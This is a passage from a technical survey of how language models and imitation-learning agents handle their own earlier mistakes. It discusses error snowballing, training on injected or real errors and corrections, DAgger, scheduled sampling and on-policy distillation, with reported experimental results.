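The evidence fits the prediction account somewhat better, though it is indirect. A wrong total in the running-sum task is a whole number, just like a correct one, so it can affect the model only if the model detects that it doesn't match the dictionary. Larger models handled long conversations better, and would be expected to handle unfamiliar text better too, but they were no less affected by errors. Sinha and colleagues link this to in-context learning, which is learning a task from examples in the prompt. If many of the earlier replies are wrong, they serve as examples of how to get the task wrong. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly explains snowballing by saying that repeated wrong answers strengthen the association between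 the prompt and the false output.

The Wikipedia model wrote passable text after a string of random words, which also suggests that an unfamiliar prefix does limited harm. But arithmetic needs more precision than prose, so unfamiliarity could still matter there. The success of thinking models doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because RL both makes a model's own mistakes more familiar to it and rewards right answers over likely ones.

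A more direct test could tell the model that a faulty program had overwritten some of its earlier replies at random. If the model had been treating those errors as evidence about the writer, its accuracy should improve, even though the prefix would be no more familiar. Another test could give the model a history that is correct but strange, for instance with each total written in a different language. Accuracy should fall if unfamiliarity is the problem, but not if the model predicts new errors from earlier ones, because the history would contain no errors.

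The kind of mistake that follows would also help identify its cause. If every planted error made the total exactly 10 too high, a model continuing the pattern should tend to add 10 too many again. An unfamiliar prefix would be more likely to cause errors of various sizes. Sinha and colleagues ran none of these tests.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from SFT. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were trained with RL as well as SFT, and so were several of the models in the running-sum and agent experiments. All of these models had also learnt from pretraining text with many errors. GPT-2 and the Wikipedia model were trained only with teacher forcing, but on ordinary prose rather than correct solutions to problems.

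A cleaner experiment would test a base model on altered histories before and after fine-tuning it only on correct running sums. If SFT on correct examples makes a model more vulnerable to its own mistakes, its accuracy should fall more steeply after fine-tuning as the share of errors in the history rises. Sinha and colleagues say that fine-tuning on the task might change their results, but they tested only existing models.

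## Do examples of mistakes and corrections teach a model to recover?

If models handle their own mistakes badly because the demonstrations contain few mistakes, an obvious remedy is to add mistakes together with their corrections. Roboticists have done something similar since Pomerleau shifted ALVINN's camera images, but the approach has worked less reliably with language models.

### Disturbing the driver

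Bansal and Krizhevsky (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that even 30 million examples of good driving did not teach a car to handle complex situations. They therefore altered the expert's recorded driving so that some of it ended in a collision or off the road, and added penalties for these outcomes to the imitation loss.

Another method is to add noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording them, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend for unstable systems. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adjusted the noise to approximate the trained robot's own errors. When people taught a robot to grasp objects in clutter, the robot did 62% better on average with DART than with behaviour cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger, which lets the partly trained robot act, ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator.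 Running such poor policies could be harmful on a real machine.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained a driving policy in a simulator that generates video in response to the policy's steering. A second model supplies the correct action. It is given the position the human driver reached a few seconds later, so it can plan a path back to that point from wherever the policy has taken the car. Without this information, the second model did not steer back from a bad position.

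They also tried a simpler simulator that shifted real images geometrically, much as Pomerleau had. Larger shifts left more visible flaws in the images, and the policy learnt to predict the right action from these flaws, which are absent on a real road. Artificial mistakes in text could cause a similar problem if they differ from the mistakes a model really makes.

### False starts in school arithmetic

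A program that generates arithmetic problems can also generate every correct step, so it can easily insert a wrong one and follow it with the right one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each quantity depends on others, and the model has to find an order in which it can calculate them. The arithmetic is simple and uses remainders after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depends on.

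The program inserted this kind of mistake. Before each step, it added a false start with probability $p$, followed by a marker that cancelled it. It could do this several times in a row, so the average number of false starts per correct step was

$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or one per step when $p$ is 0.5.

Ye and colleagues pretrained some models on these solutions and others on the same number of tokens of error-free solutions, so the models trained on errors had fewer problems to learn from. The table gives each model's accuracy on one set of problems that needed 23 operations, and its average accuracy over all the tests. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. In the masked versions, the false starts did not count towards the loss.

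| Chance of a false start | 23 operations | 23 operations, masked | All tests | All tests, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.7 | – | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 83.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 94.8 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Masking made almost no difference on average, even though without it the model trains directly on mistakes. This is because any particular false start is rare. If two quantities are ready at some step and eight are not, then even when $p$ is 0.5, each correct choice has a probability of 25% and each wrong one only about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still pick a correct one. With $p$ at 0.2, the models cancelled a step less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

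Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and added a small detector that used the model's internal activations to predict whether a quantity was ready to be computed. The detector was right 99% of the time. Whenever it found that the model had started on a quantity that wasn't ready, the model went back and sampled the step again, with up to ten retries per solution. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. One reason is that the detector recognised only about 60% of the model's own first mistakes.

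Adding the corrections after pretraining was much less effective. LoRA fine-tuning did not significantly improve a model pretrained on error-free solutions at any setting tried, and small adapters made it worse. Full fine-tuning worked, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining.

They also tried mistakes that can be generated without understanding the problem, by inserting a later step from the same solution before the current one and then cancelling it. This worked nearly as well as carefully constructed errors, although the inserted step was sometimes possible at that point. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the model learning not to skip ahead, which prevents mistakes rather than correcting them.

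### Artificial errors and real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could be enough. They trained three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and on four-by-four Sudoku. In 80% of the demonstrations every step was correct. In the rest, one to four randomly chosen steps had an artificial error, an admission and a correction, like this one for 1234 × 5678:

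```
9872 + 86380 = 106252
Ah! I made a mistake.
9872 + 86380 = 96252
```

The loss ignored the wrong line and covered the other two.

To make their artificial errors realistic, Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes of models fine-tuned only on correct solutions. They then checked the match in multiplication. For each of 100 solutions with a real mistake, they used a program to generate 10,000 artificial errors at the same step. The exact mistake appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3. This is a lenient test, since a mistake with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt would appear 63% of the time. But in 70% of Qwen2.5's cases, the program had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact mistake on each attempt.

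Wu and colleagues then tested the models trained on corrections with solutions that each stopped right after the first error. These were real errors made by the models trained only on correct solutions. The models trained on corrections had to write in the next line that there was a mistake, and correct it in the line after.

| Model and task | Response | Artificial errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
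| Qwen2.5, multiplication | admitted | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | admitted | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | admitted | 94% | 8% |

Models that admitted a real mistake often wrote the same wrong line again. Choosing tokens more randomly did not help much.

Accuracy on whole problems rose by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for Gemma 3. Qwen2.5 already solved 92% of the multiplication problems without the artificial errors, so it had little room to improve. Correcting 40% of its remaining failures would have brought it only to about 95%. The test of individual errors was also strict, because a model that noticed a mistake several lines later got no credit.

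### Why coverage was not enough

The coverage figures show that the program could produce the real mistake at the step where the model made it. But in the training data, the program put mistakes at random steps, whereas a model makes mistakes mostly on steps that are hard for it.

Suppose one step in 20 is hard, and the model gets 10% of the hard steps and 0.1% of the easy ones wrong. About 84% of the model's own errors then fall on hard steps, compared with 5% of randomly placed errors. If the model can correct every error on an easy step but only 30% of those on hard steps, it will correct 41% of its own errors and 96.5% of the randomly placed ones. This is close to Qwen2.5's result in multiplication, even though the example assumes that the two kinds of error involve the same wrong numbers at any given step.

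In the sum above, a model that would have calculated 96252 itself can detect that 106252 differs from its own result, and write its own result instead. But if the model wrote 106252 itself, repeating the same calculation will probably give 106252 again. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to calculate and to check separately, without learning to change its calculation when the check fails.

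Wu and colleagues also considered whether checking is as hard as solving. That may be true of a multiplication step, but in Sudoku it's easier to see that a number breaks a rule than to find the right number. Accuracy improved more in Sudoku, but Qwen2.5 flagged only 8% of its real errors there. However, they measured coverage only in multiplication, so the artificial Sudoku errors may have matched the real ones less well.

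Their results conflict less with those of Ye and colleagues than they first appear to. Ye and colleagues got their large gains from pretraining, and the adapters they tried for fine-tuning also failed. In both studies, models could often detect mistakes they could not correct, and they were worse at detecting their own.

The number of errors doesn't seem to explain the difference. A multiplication in Wu and colleagues' format takes seven steps, so on average about 7% of the steps had an artificial error, and Ye and colleagues saw some improvement at 5%. The kind of mistake may matter more. After a false start, a model can choose another quantity from the problem, whereas it can't work out the right sum from a wrong one. Pretraining a model on corrected multiplications would help to separate the effect of the training stage from that of the task.

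### Correcting a complete answer

Even training on a model's own errors may not be enough to teach it to recover. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH and then asked it to correct any error and rewrite its solution. They built two kinds of SFT dataset from its answers. One, based on STaR, kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong first answer into a right second one. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with separately generated right ones. Extended versions of the datasets also included examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

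| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, extended | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, extended | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best result was a net gain of 1.8 points from the first answer to the second. Pair-SFT achieved this mainly by spoiling fewer right answers than the untrained model did, and it corrected hardly any more wrong ones. With the extended data, the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", because training had taught the model to make few or no changes. The SFT loss has no term for improvement between the two answers, so it does nothing specific to prevent this.

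They also found a version of own-error shift. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers by the original model, even on held-out problems, but worse at correcting its own new answers. Training changes which mistakes a model makes, so a fixed dataset goes out of date even if all the errors in it originally came from that model.

SCoRe, the RL method that Kumar and colleagues propose, trains the model to correct the answers it currently gives. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. On MATH, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from the first answer to the second. After SCoRe, it rose by about 4.4 points, a difference of 15.6.

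### Errors that agents really made

Research from 2026 reports better results with supervised training on real failures. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined short computer tasks into long ones for which a program had the correct value at every step. Six agents attempted the tasks, and Hu and colleagues traced each failure to the action that caused it. In one case, an agent miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. The median error became evident 17 steps after the agent made it.

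To create the training data, Hu and colleagues stopped failed runs at several points after the mistake. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to finish the task from each point with a hint about what had gone wrong, and a teacher model took over if it kept failing. The researchers kept only continuations that completed the task, removed the hints and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 8,577 of the resulting runs. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same tasks.

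In the first three rows of the table, the model starts from Qwen's own failed runs on other tasks. In the last two, it starts from scratch, first on the benchmark that supplied the short tasks (MyPCBench) and then on unrelated web tasks (Odysseys). A task counts as completed if the model succeeds at least once in three tries.

| Measure | Before | Successful runs | Recovery runs |
|---|---|---|---|
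| Noticed the earlier error | 19.9% | 23.6% | 35.2% |
| Score for partial completion | 5.0% | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| Completed the task after the error | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Completed MyPCBench tasks | 9.2% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| Completed Odysseys tasks | 24.1% | 28.4% | 34.9% |

The model became much better at noticing errors, but it still almost never repaired one completely. A language model judged noticing by whether the agent had written that something was wrong with the earlier work. Every run in this test contained an error, so a model that had merely learnt to be suspicious would also score well, although this model's improvement from a fresh start suggests that it learnt more than that. Noticing errors also did little good in general. On average, the six agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs in which they noticed the error and 12.2% of runs in which they didn't.

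Oddly, the gains were largest on tasks with a fresh start. The model may have got better at repairing small errors during a task. The training sets may also have differed in difficulty. Hints let Qwen finish tasks it would otherwise have failed, while the comparison set contained only tasks that an agent had completed without hints.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, applied the idea to agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They saved the state of the computer after Qwen3.5-9B failed a task, then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. They told this model that the earlier attempt had failed, but not why. SFT on about 6,000 successful repairs raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of difficult terminal tasks, from 20.2% to 25.8%. Without a comparison model trained on the stronger model's ordinary successes, it is unclear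 how much of this gain came from learning to recover. The training prompts also stated that the previous attempt had failed, so the agent did not have to detect the failure.

The simplest method needs no stronger model. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. They kept the first half of each failed attempt, sampled five new endings for it, and selected the endings that reached the right answer. They then trained the model on the results, computing the loss only on the new endings. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of attempts that were correct from the start. The advantage over training on correct attempts was smaller on the other tests.

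Some of the first halves may not have contained an error. The problems probably differed too, since a problem the model solves every time provides no failed attempts. The model had also learnt from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which often includes backtracking, so the training may have strengthened a habit it already had.

Chen and colleagues also claim that recovery data keeps helping as the dataset grows, whereas training on correct attempts stops helping. On AIME 2025, however, a single round of recovery data stopped helping too. When the dataset grew from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.0% with correct attempts and from 40.0% to 33.3% with single-round recovery data. Accuracy with 10,000 examples rose to 43.3% only when they added a second round, built from recovery attempts that had failed.

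### Where the successes differ

Hu, Xie and Chen's teams all used mistakes from real runs, which occur at the steps that are hard for models. This cannot fully explain their better results, because Kumar and colleagues also used a model's own mistakes and gained almost nothing. Their model could keep its first answer, whereas an agent with an unfinished order, or a model with half a solution, has to continue. The agents also had information that the multiplication models lacked. A terminal shows whether a command worked, but a model checking its own multiplication can only repeat a calculation it may have got wrong.

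The contrast also depends on what the researchers measured. Wu and colleagues' 10-point gain in final accuracy on Sudoku is larger than the accuracy advantage of recovery data over correct attempts on AIME 2025. Hu and colleagues' training achieved very little when measured by complete recovery from an error.

Training on an agent's own recent mistakes seems to help more than a fixed dataset can. Xie and colleagues compared standard RL with a version in which about a fifth of the practice started from the agent's recent failures. Standard RL reached 28.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the modified version reached 34.8%. Even then, in four of the five error categories examined, the agent recovered from no more than 32% of its errors. The exception was mistakes in using commands, where the terminal is most likely to report an error.

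## Does training on the model's own outputs solve the problem?

A fixed set of corrections goes out of date as the model changes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, keeps collecting new ones:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
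4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best on held-out tests.

DAgger trains on the states the learner reaches because errors there determine how well it performs. It needs several rounds because each new policy reaches somewhat different states, and it keeps the old data so that a new policy doesn't repeat earlier mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies is nearly as accurate on its own states as the best single policy would be on all the collected data. In their test on a kart-racing game, after 15 rounds DAgger had produced a driver that never fell off the track.

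DAgger is impractical for text when the expert is a person, because they would have to read thousands of unfinished, flawed answers and choose the next token for each. Later methods either remove the expert or replace the person with a model.

### Mixing in the model's own tokens

Samy Bengio and colleagues (2015) tried to do without the expert in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Each token in the prefix comes from the demonstration with probability $\varepsilon$, as in teacher forcing, and otherwise from the model. The value of $\varepsilon$ starts near 1 and falls during training, so the model is gradually exposed to more of its own text. The target is always the demonstration's next token.

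Ferenc Huszár (2015) pointed out the flaw in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*. When the model chooses a token, the demonstration's next token may no longer fit the prefix. Take responses of two tokens, and let $P$ be the expert's distribution. Even with unlimited data, the probability that the model learns for token $b$ after token $a$ is

$$q(b \mid a) = \varepsilon\, P(b \mid a) + (1-\varepsilon)\, P(b).$$

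Suppose half the demonstrations say "New York" and half say "Los Angeles". If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a perfectly trained model follows "New" with "Angeles" a quarter of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, it does so half the time, because the first word it sampled carries no information about the target.

The same happens in arithmetic. Suppose that, while working out 1234 × 5678, the model has so far written "1234 × 8 = 984" where the demonstration has 987. The target for the next digit is still 2, and the target for the final total is still 7,006,652, although the model's lines now add up to 7,006,622. Such training teaches a model to ignore its own working. DAgger avoids this because the expert reads the altered prefix before answering.

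### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation keeps the main idea of DAgger but uses a stronger model as the expert. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) set out a general form of it in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes a response, and at each position the teacher reads the student's prefix and gives its own probabilities for the next token. If $s_t$ is the prefix at position $t$, the usual loss is

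$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t} \sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid s_t)}.$$

The inner sum, over all possible tokens $v$, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token, and large if the student often generates tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

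Suppose the student has written "1234 × 8 = 98" and gives the right digit, 7, a probability of 0.3 and the wrong digit, 4, a probability of 0.7. The teacher gives them 0.98 and 0.02. The reverse KL divergence is then

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.98} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.02} \approx 2.13.$$

To save computation, many developers score only the token that the student actually wrote, using the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the student writes 4 and then 2, the scores might be:

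| Token written | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Training makes the 4 less likely and leaves the 2 alone. On-policy distillation therefore has the form of RL with a separate reward for each token, as the derivation in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows.

The gains can be large. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported in 2025 that SFT on 400,000 prompts brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and that about 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised this to 70%. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026). Its average accuracy over eight tests rose from 22.5% to 30.8% with RL and to 39.4% with on-policy distillation. The comparison favours distillation somewhat, because the teacher was a larger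 model that had already been trained with RL on problems from the same pool.

### Skills and facts

Such results don't show how much of the gain comes from training on the student's own prefixes. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated the effect of the prefixes from that of the loss. Their "facts" were tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model has to memorise the entries. The "skill" was evaluating expressions with separate branches, such as $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$, where each operation is a table lookup. The student had memorised 20 tables but could only evaluate expressions from left to right.

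One teacher could also handle branches. Its students solved an average of 79.1% of problems with arrangements of branches that appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra ability. Another teacher could answer questions about five extra tables. Its students answered only 13.1% of questions about those tables correctly, and the best of the four models reached 33.0%.

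The direction of the KL divergence explains most of the failure with facts. Forward KL swaps the student and the teacher in the formula, so it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher favours. With forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was almost the same when the prefixes came from demonstrations instead of the student.

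The gradients show why. Suppose a student gives the right digit a probability of 0.001 and each of the nine wrong digits 0.111, while the teacher gives the right digit 0.991 and each of the others 0.001. If $p_j$ is the student's probability for token $j$, $q_j$ the teacher's, and $D$ the reverse KL divergence, the derivatives with respect to the student's score for that token are

$$\text{reverse: } p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - D\right) \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } p_j - q_j.$$

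For the right digit, these come to −0.012 and −0.99, so forward KL raises its score about 85 times as strongly. The reverse divergence is large, at 4.7, but the loss barely pushes the student towards the right digit because nearly all of the student's probability is on digits that are equally wrong.

Training on the student's own prefixes helped with the skill, though the effect was smaller. With reverse KL, the typical probability that Qwen3-4B assigned to a complete correct solution rose from about 19% with prefixes from demonstrations to 29% with its own. With forward KL, it rose from 23% to 45%. The probability also rose for Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy improved in three of the four comparisons. This is good evidence that training on self-written prefixes helps in its own right.

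Tang and Yang found a similar contrast with real questions, but the evidence is weaker. After distillation from a mathematics teacher, a student solved 48 of 201 competition problems, up from 35. Distillation from a teacher that knew recent facts but was worse at mathematics than the student also raised the score, to 39. The student still knew only about 10% of those facts afterwards, although the teacher knew 85%.

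On-policy training with reverse KL can also reduce the variety of a student's outputs, as repeated SFT can. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that reverse KL may concentrate the student's probability on only some of the continuations that are likely under the teacher. If the teacher writes "Total" and "Sum" equally often and the student always writes "Total", the reverse KL divergence is only 0.69, while the forward KL divergence is infinite. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came from positions where its entropy was high, compared with 6.8% of the distilled student's.

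### The model as its own teacher

A developer may have demonstrations but no stronger model whose probabilities are available. In self-distillation, which Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in January 2026, the same model plays both parts. As the student it reads only the prompt, and as the teacher it also reads a demonstration $c$. The loss at each prefix then compares

$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t}) \quad\text{with}\quad p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, c,\, y_{<t}).$$

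Self-distillation makes better use of a demonstration than scheduled sampling does. If the student has written "New", the teacher sees both that word and the demonstration "Los Angeles", so it is unlikely to recommend "Angeles" as the next token. According to Tang and Yang's account of work by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation can also add facts, so the failure with random tables doesn't apply to every form of on-policy distillation.

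The method depends on the model being able to use the demonstration. *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a student complete worked solutions in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 96.7% on problems it already solved in most but not all attempts, but reached only 17.5% on problems it had never solved. A self-teacher is therefore likely to be weakest on the problems where the student most needs help.

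### Does the teacher correct an error or continue it?

A separate, stronger teacher has a similar weakness. After the student wrongly writes "1234 × 8 = 9842", the teacher might write "Wait" or continue to the next line. If it continues, distillation trains the student to continue past the error too. The student's predictions can then get closer to the teacher's at every prefix without the student getting more answers right.

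Yang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it often got wrong, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. They trained the student in several ways, from full fine-tuning to adding small components. Its divergence from the teacher fell during training, but its accuracy on other problems also fell in all eight configurations they counted. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each configuration, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The same procedure raised a weaker student's accuracy on the easier GSM8K problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

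The eight-out-of-eight result is less conclusive than it seems. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of the same configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The untrained student scored 46.7% once and 40.0% twice. Five of the configurations had the same untrained student as their baseline, so a lucky baseline score could have made them all look worse. The training set also included problems that the student solved up to 75% of the time, so many prefixes may have been correct. Yang and colleagues didn't check how often the teacher continued an error.

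Ma and colleagues found that teachers could be much less accurate when they continued a student's solution than when they started afresh, even if the student had written little. In *Pass the Baton*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a teacher take over briefly whenever it would have written a word such as "Wait" or "But" and the student would not. The student's accuracy on 128 problems rose from 27.7% to 42.0% when the teacher wrote about three paragraphs each time. It rose to 35.0% when the teacher supplied only the single word, so the student could evidently solve some of these problems once it was prompted to reconsider.

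Later takeovers helped less. When Xu and colleagues skipped some of the opportunities before each takeover, accuracy fell to 34.0% and then to 29.5%. They attribute this to the student's text influencing the teacher, but skipping opportunities also made takeovers rarer, which may have contributed to the drop. Even with takeovers of six paragraphs, accuracy reached only 43.6%, compared with 60.6% for the teacher working alone.

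Both teams turned these findings into training methods. Xu and colleagues distil on responses in which the teacher briefly takes over from the student. Ma and colleagues do this too, but first use RL to train the teacher to reach the right answer from the student's unfinished solutions. In their tests on Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 39.4%, adding takeovers raised this to 45.4%, and also training the teacher first raised it to 47.7%.

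### Good takeovers but poor scores

Zhao and Yu (2026) argue in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* that compounding errors don't fully explain failures in long tasks with tools. Compounding errors would make the teacher's scores useless by leading the student into states that the teacher can't handle. Zhao and Yu took late states in which the student, Qwen3.5-4B, disagreed most with its teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, and let the teacher finish each task eight times. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments. The last column gives the share of the student's failures that the teacher turned into a success in at least one takeover.

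| Environment | Student succeeded | Teacher succeeded after taking over | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The teacher could often finish the task from these states, but its scores hardly discouraged the student from delaying. Each extra search or look around the room seems reasonable by itself, and a teacher that scores one token at a time doesn't account for the student running out of turns. When Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful endings, the probabilities it assigned to the student's hedging and searching words fell by 6 to 17%, about two to three times as much as for the student's other words.

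The mathematics of the loss leaves out the same thing. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, split its gradient into two parts. If $\ell(y)$ is the average disagreement along a response $y$, then

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term reduces disagreement with the teacher at the prefixes the student has reached, and the second makes the student less likely to reach prefixes where disagreement is high. Ordinary on-policy distillation uses only the first term. Even the second would measure only disagreement with the teacher, not failure at the task.

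Zhao and Yu then trained a copy of the teacher to give the scores the teacher would have given after seeing a successful ending. They chose the endings by agreement among the takeovers or by a language model's judgement, so they needed no reward. The table gives success rates on held-out tasks.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 63.1% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
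| Student before training | 43.4% | 33.7% | 28.0% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Student, retrained teacher | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |

Three rival methods tried to keep the student near states that the teacher could handle, for example by shortening episodes. For this student, they did worse than ordinary distillation on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and about the same on WebShop. These results count against a simple compounding-error explanation, although some of the methods helped a smaller student.

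Early mistakes still seem to have done damage. On WebShop, the teacher succeeded in 33.5% of held-out tasks when it started from the beginning but in only 10.2% of its takeovers, when it also had fewer turns left. The teacher also had eight tries to the student's one, which raises the number of rescued failures. The retrained teacher had in effect learnt from selected successes, so it may have become a better agent as well as a better judge. Ordinary distillation had already brought the student slightly above the original teacher's level, so there was perhaps little more to gain by imitating that teacher.

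### Teachers that are too different

Distillation can also work poorly when the teacher is too different from the student. Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of teacher, larger models and copies of the student trained with more RL, in runs of 200 updates each. The last column shows how much of the initial accuracy gap between student and teacher closed.

| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gap closed |
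|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, code | Copy after RL | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Copy after RL | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | Skywork-7B | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B after RL | 65.1% | 22.8 | 47.5% |
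| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

With the larger teachers, the loss soon stopped falling even though much of the disagreement remained. SFT on the teacher's responses did no better than on-policy distillation with any of the three larger teachers tested, and using it as a preliminary stage didn't raise the final accuracy in the two cases tried.

However, the share of the gap closed can understate how much a strong teacher helps. The largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher trained with RL, even though the student closed less than half the gap. A developer who wants the best student might reasonably choose that teacher.

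Zhao and colleagues found that the gradient weakened early in the failing runs they examined, but they did not establish why. The unknown-digit example also combines a large loss with a weak gradient. A student's training may stall in this way whenever the teacher gives high probability to tokens that the student gives almost none, which is more likely if the two models reason differently. This explanation fits the success of teachers derived from the student.

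### What a reward for the whole rollout adds

RL rewards a rollout by its outcome, so a student that keeps searching until it runs out of turns gets no reward. The student can also learn to do better than any available teacher. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares single actions before and after RL to find the source of the improvement.

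Both versions of Qwen3-4B faced identical situations in FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in programming with feedback from tests. In ordinary situations, the RL-trained model chose the better action only 42.8% of the time on FrozenLake and 46.8% in programming. After an artificial error, it did so 65.7% and 67.3% of the time. It also completed the task more often after the error, succeeding 51.3% of the time against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming.

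Zhu and colleagues also tested recovery from errors that the models had really made. They collected 191 unfinished runs in which a tool call had just failed, about half from the original model and half from the RL-trained version, and gave both models one action to correct each error. The RL-trained model succeeded in 41.4% of cases and the original in 27.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the corrections that SFT models learnt from injected errors, this improvement shows up on real mistakes. But the RL-trained model still failed to correct most of them in one action. The experiment also didn't compare RL with further SFT, so it doesn't show that RL is the better way to teach recovery.

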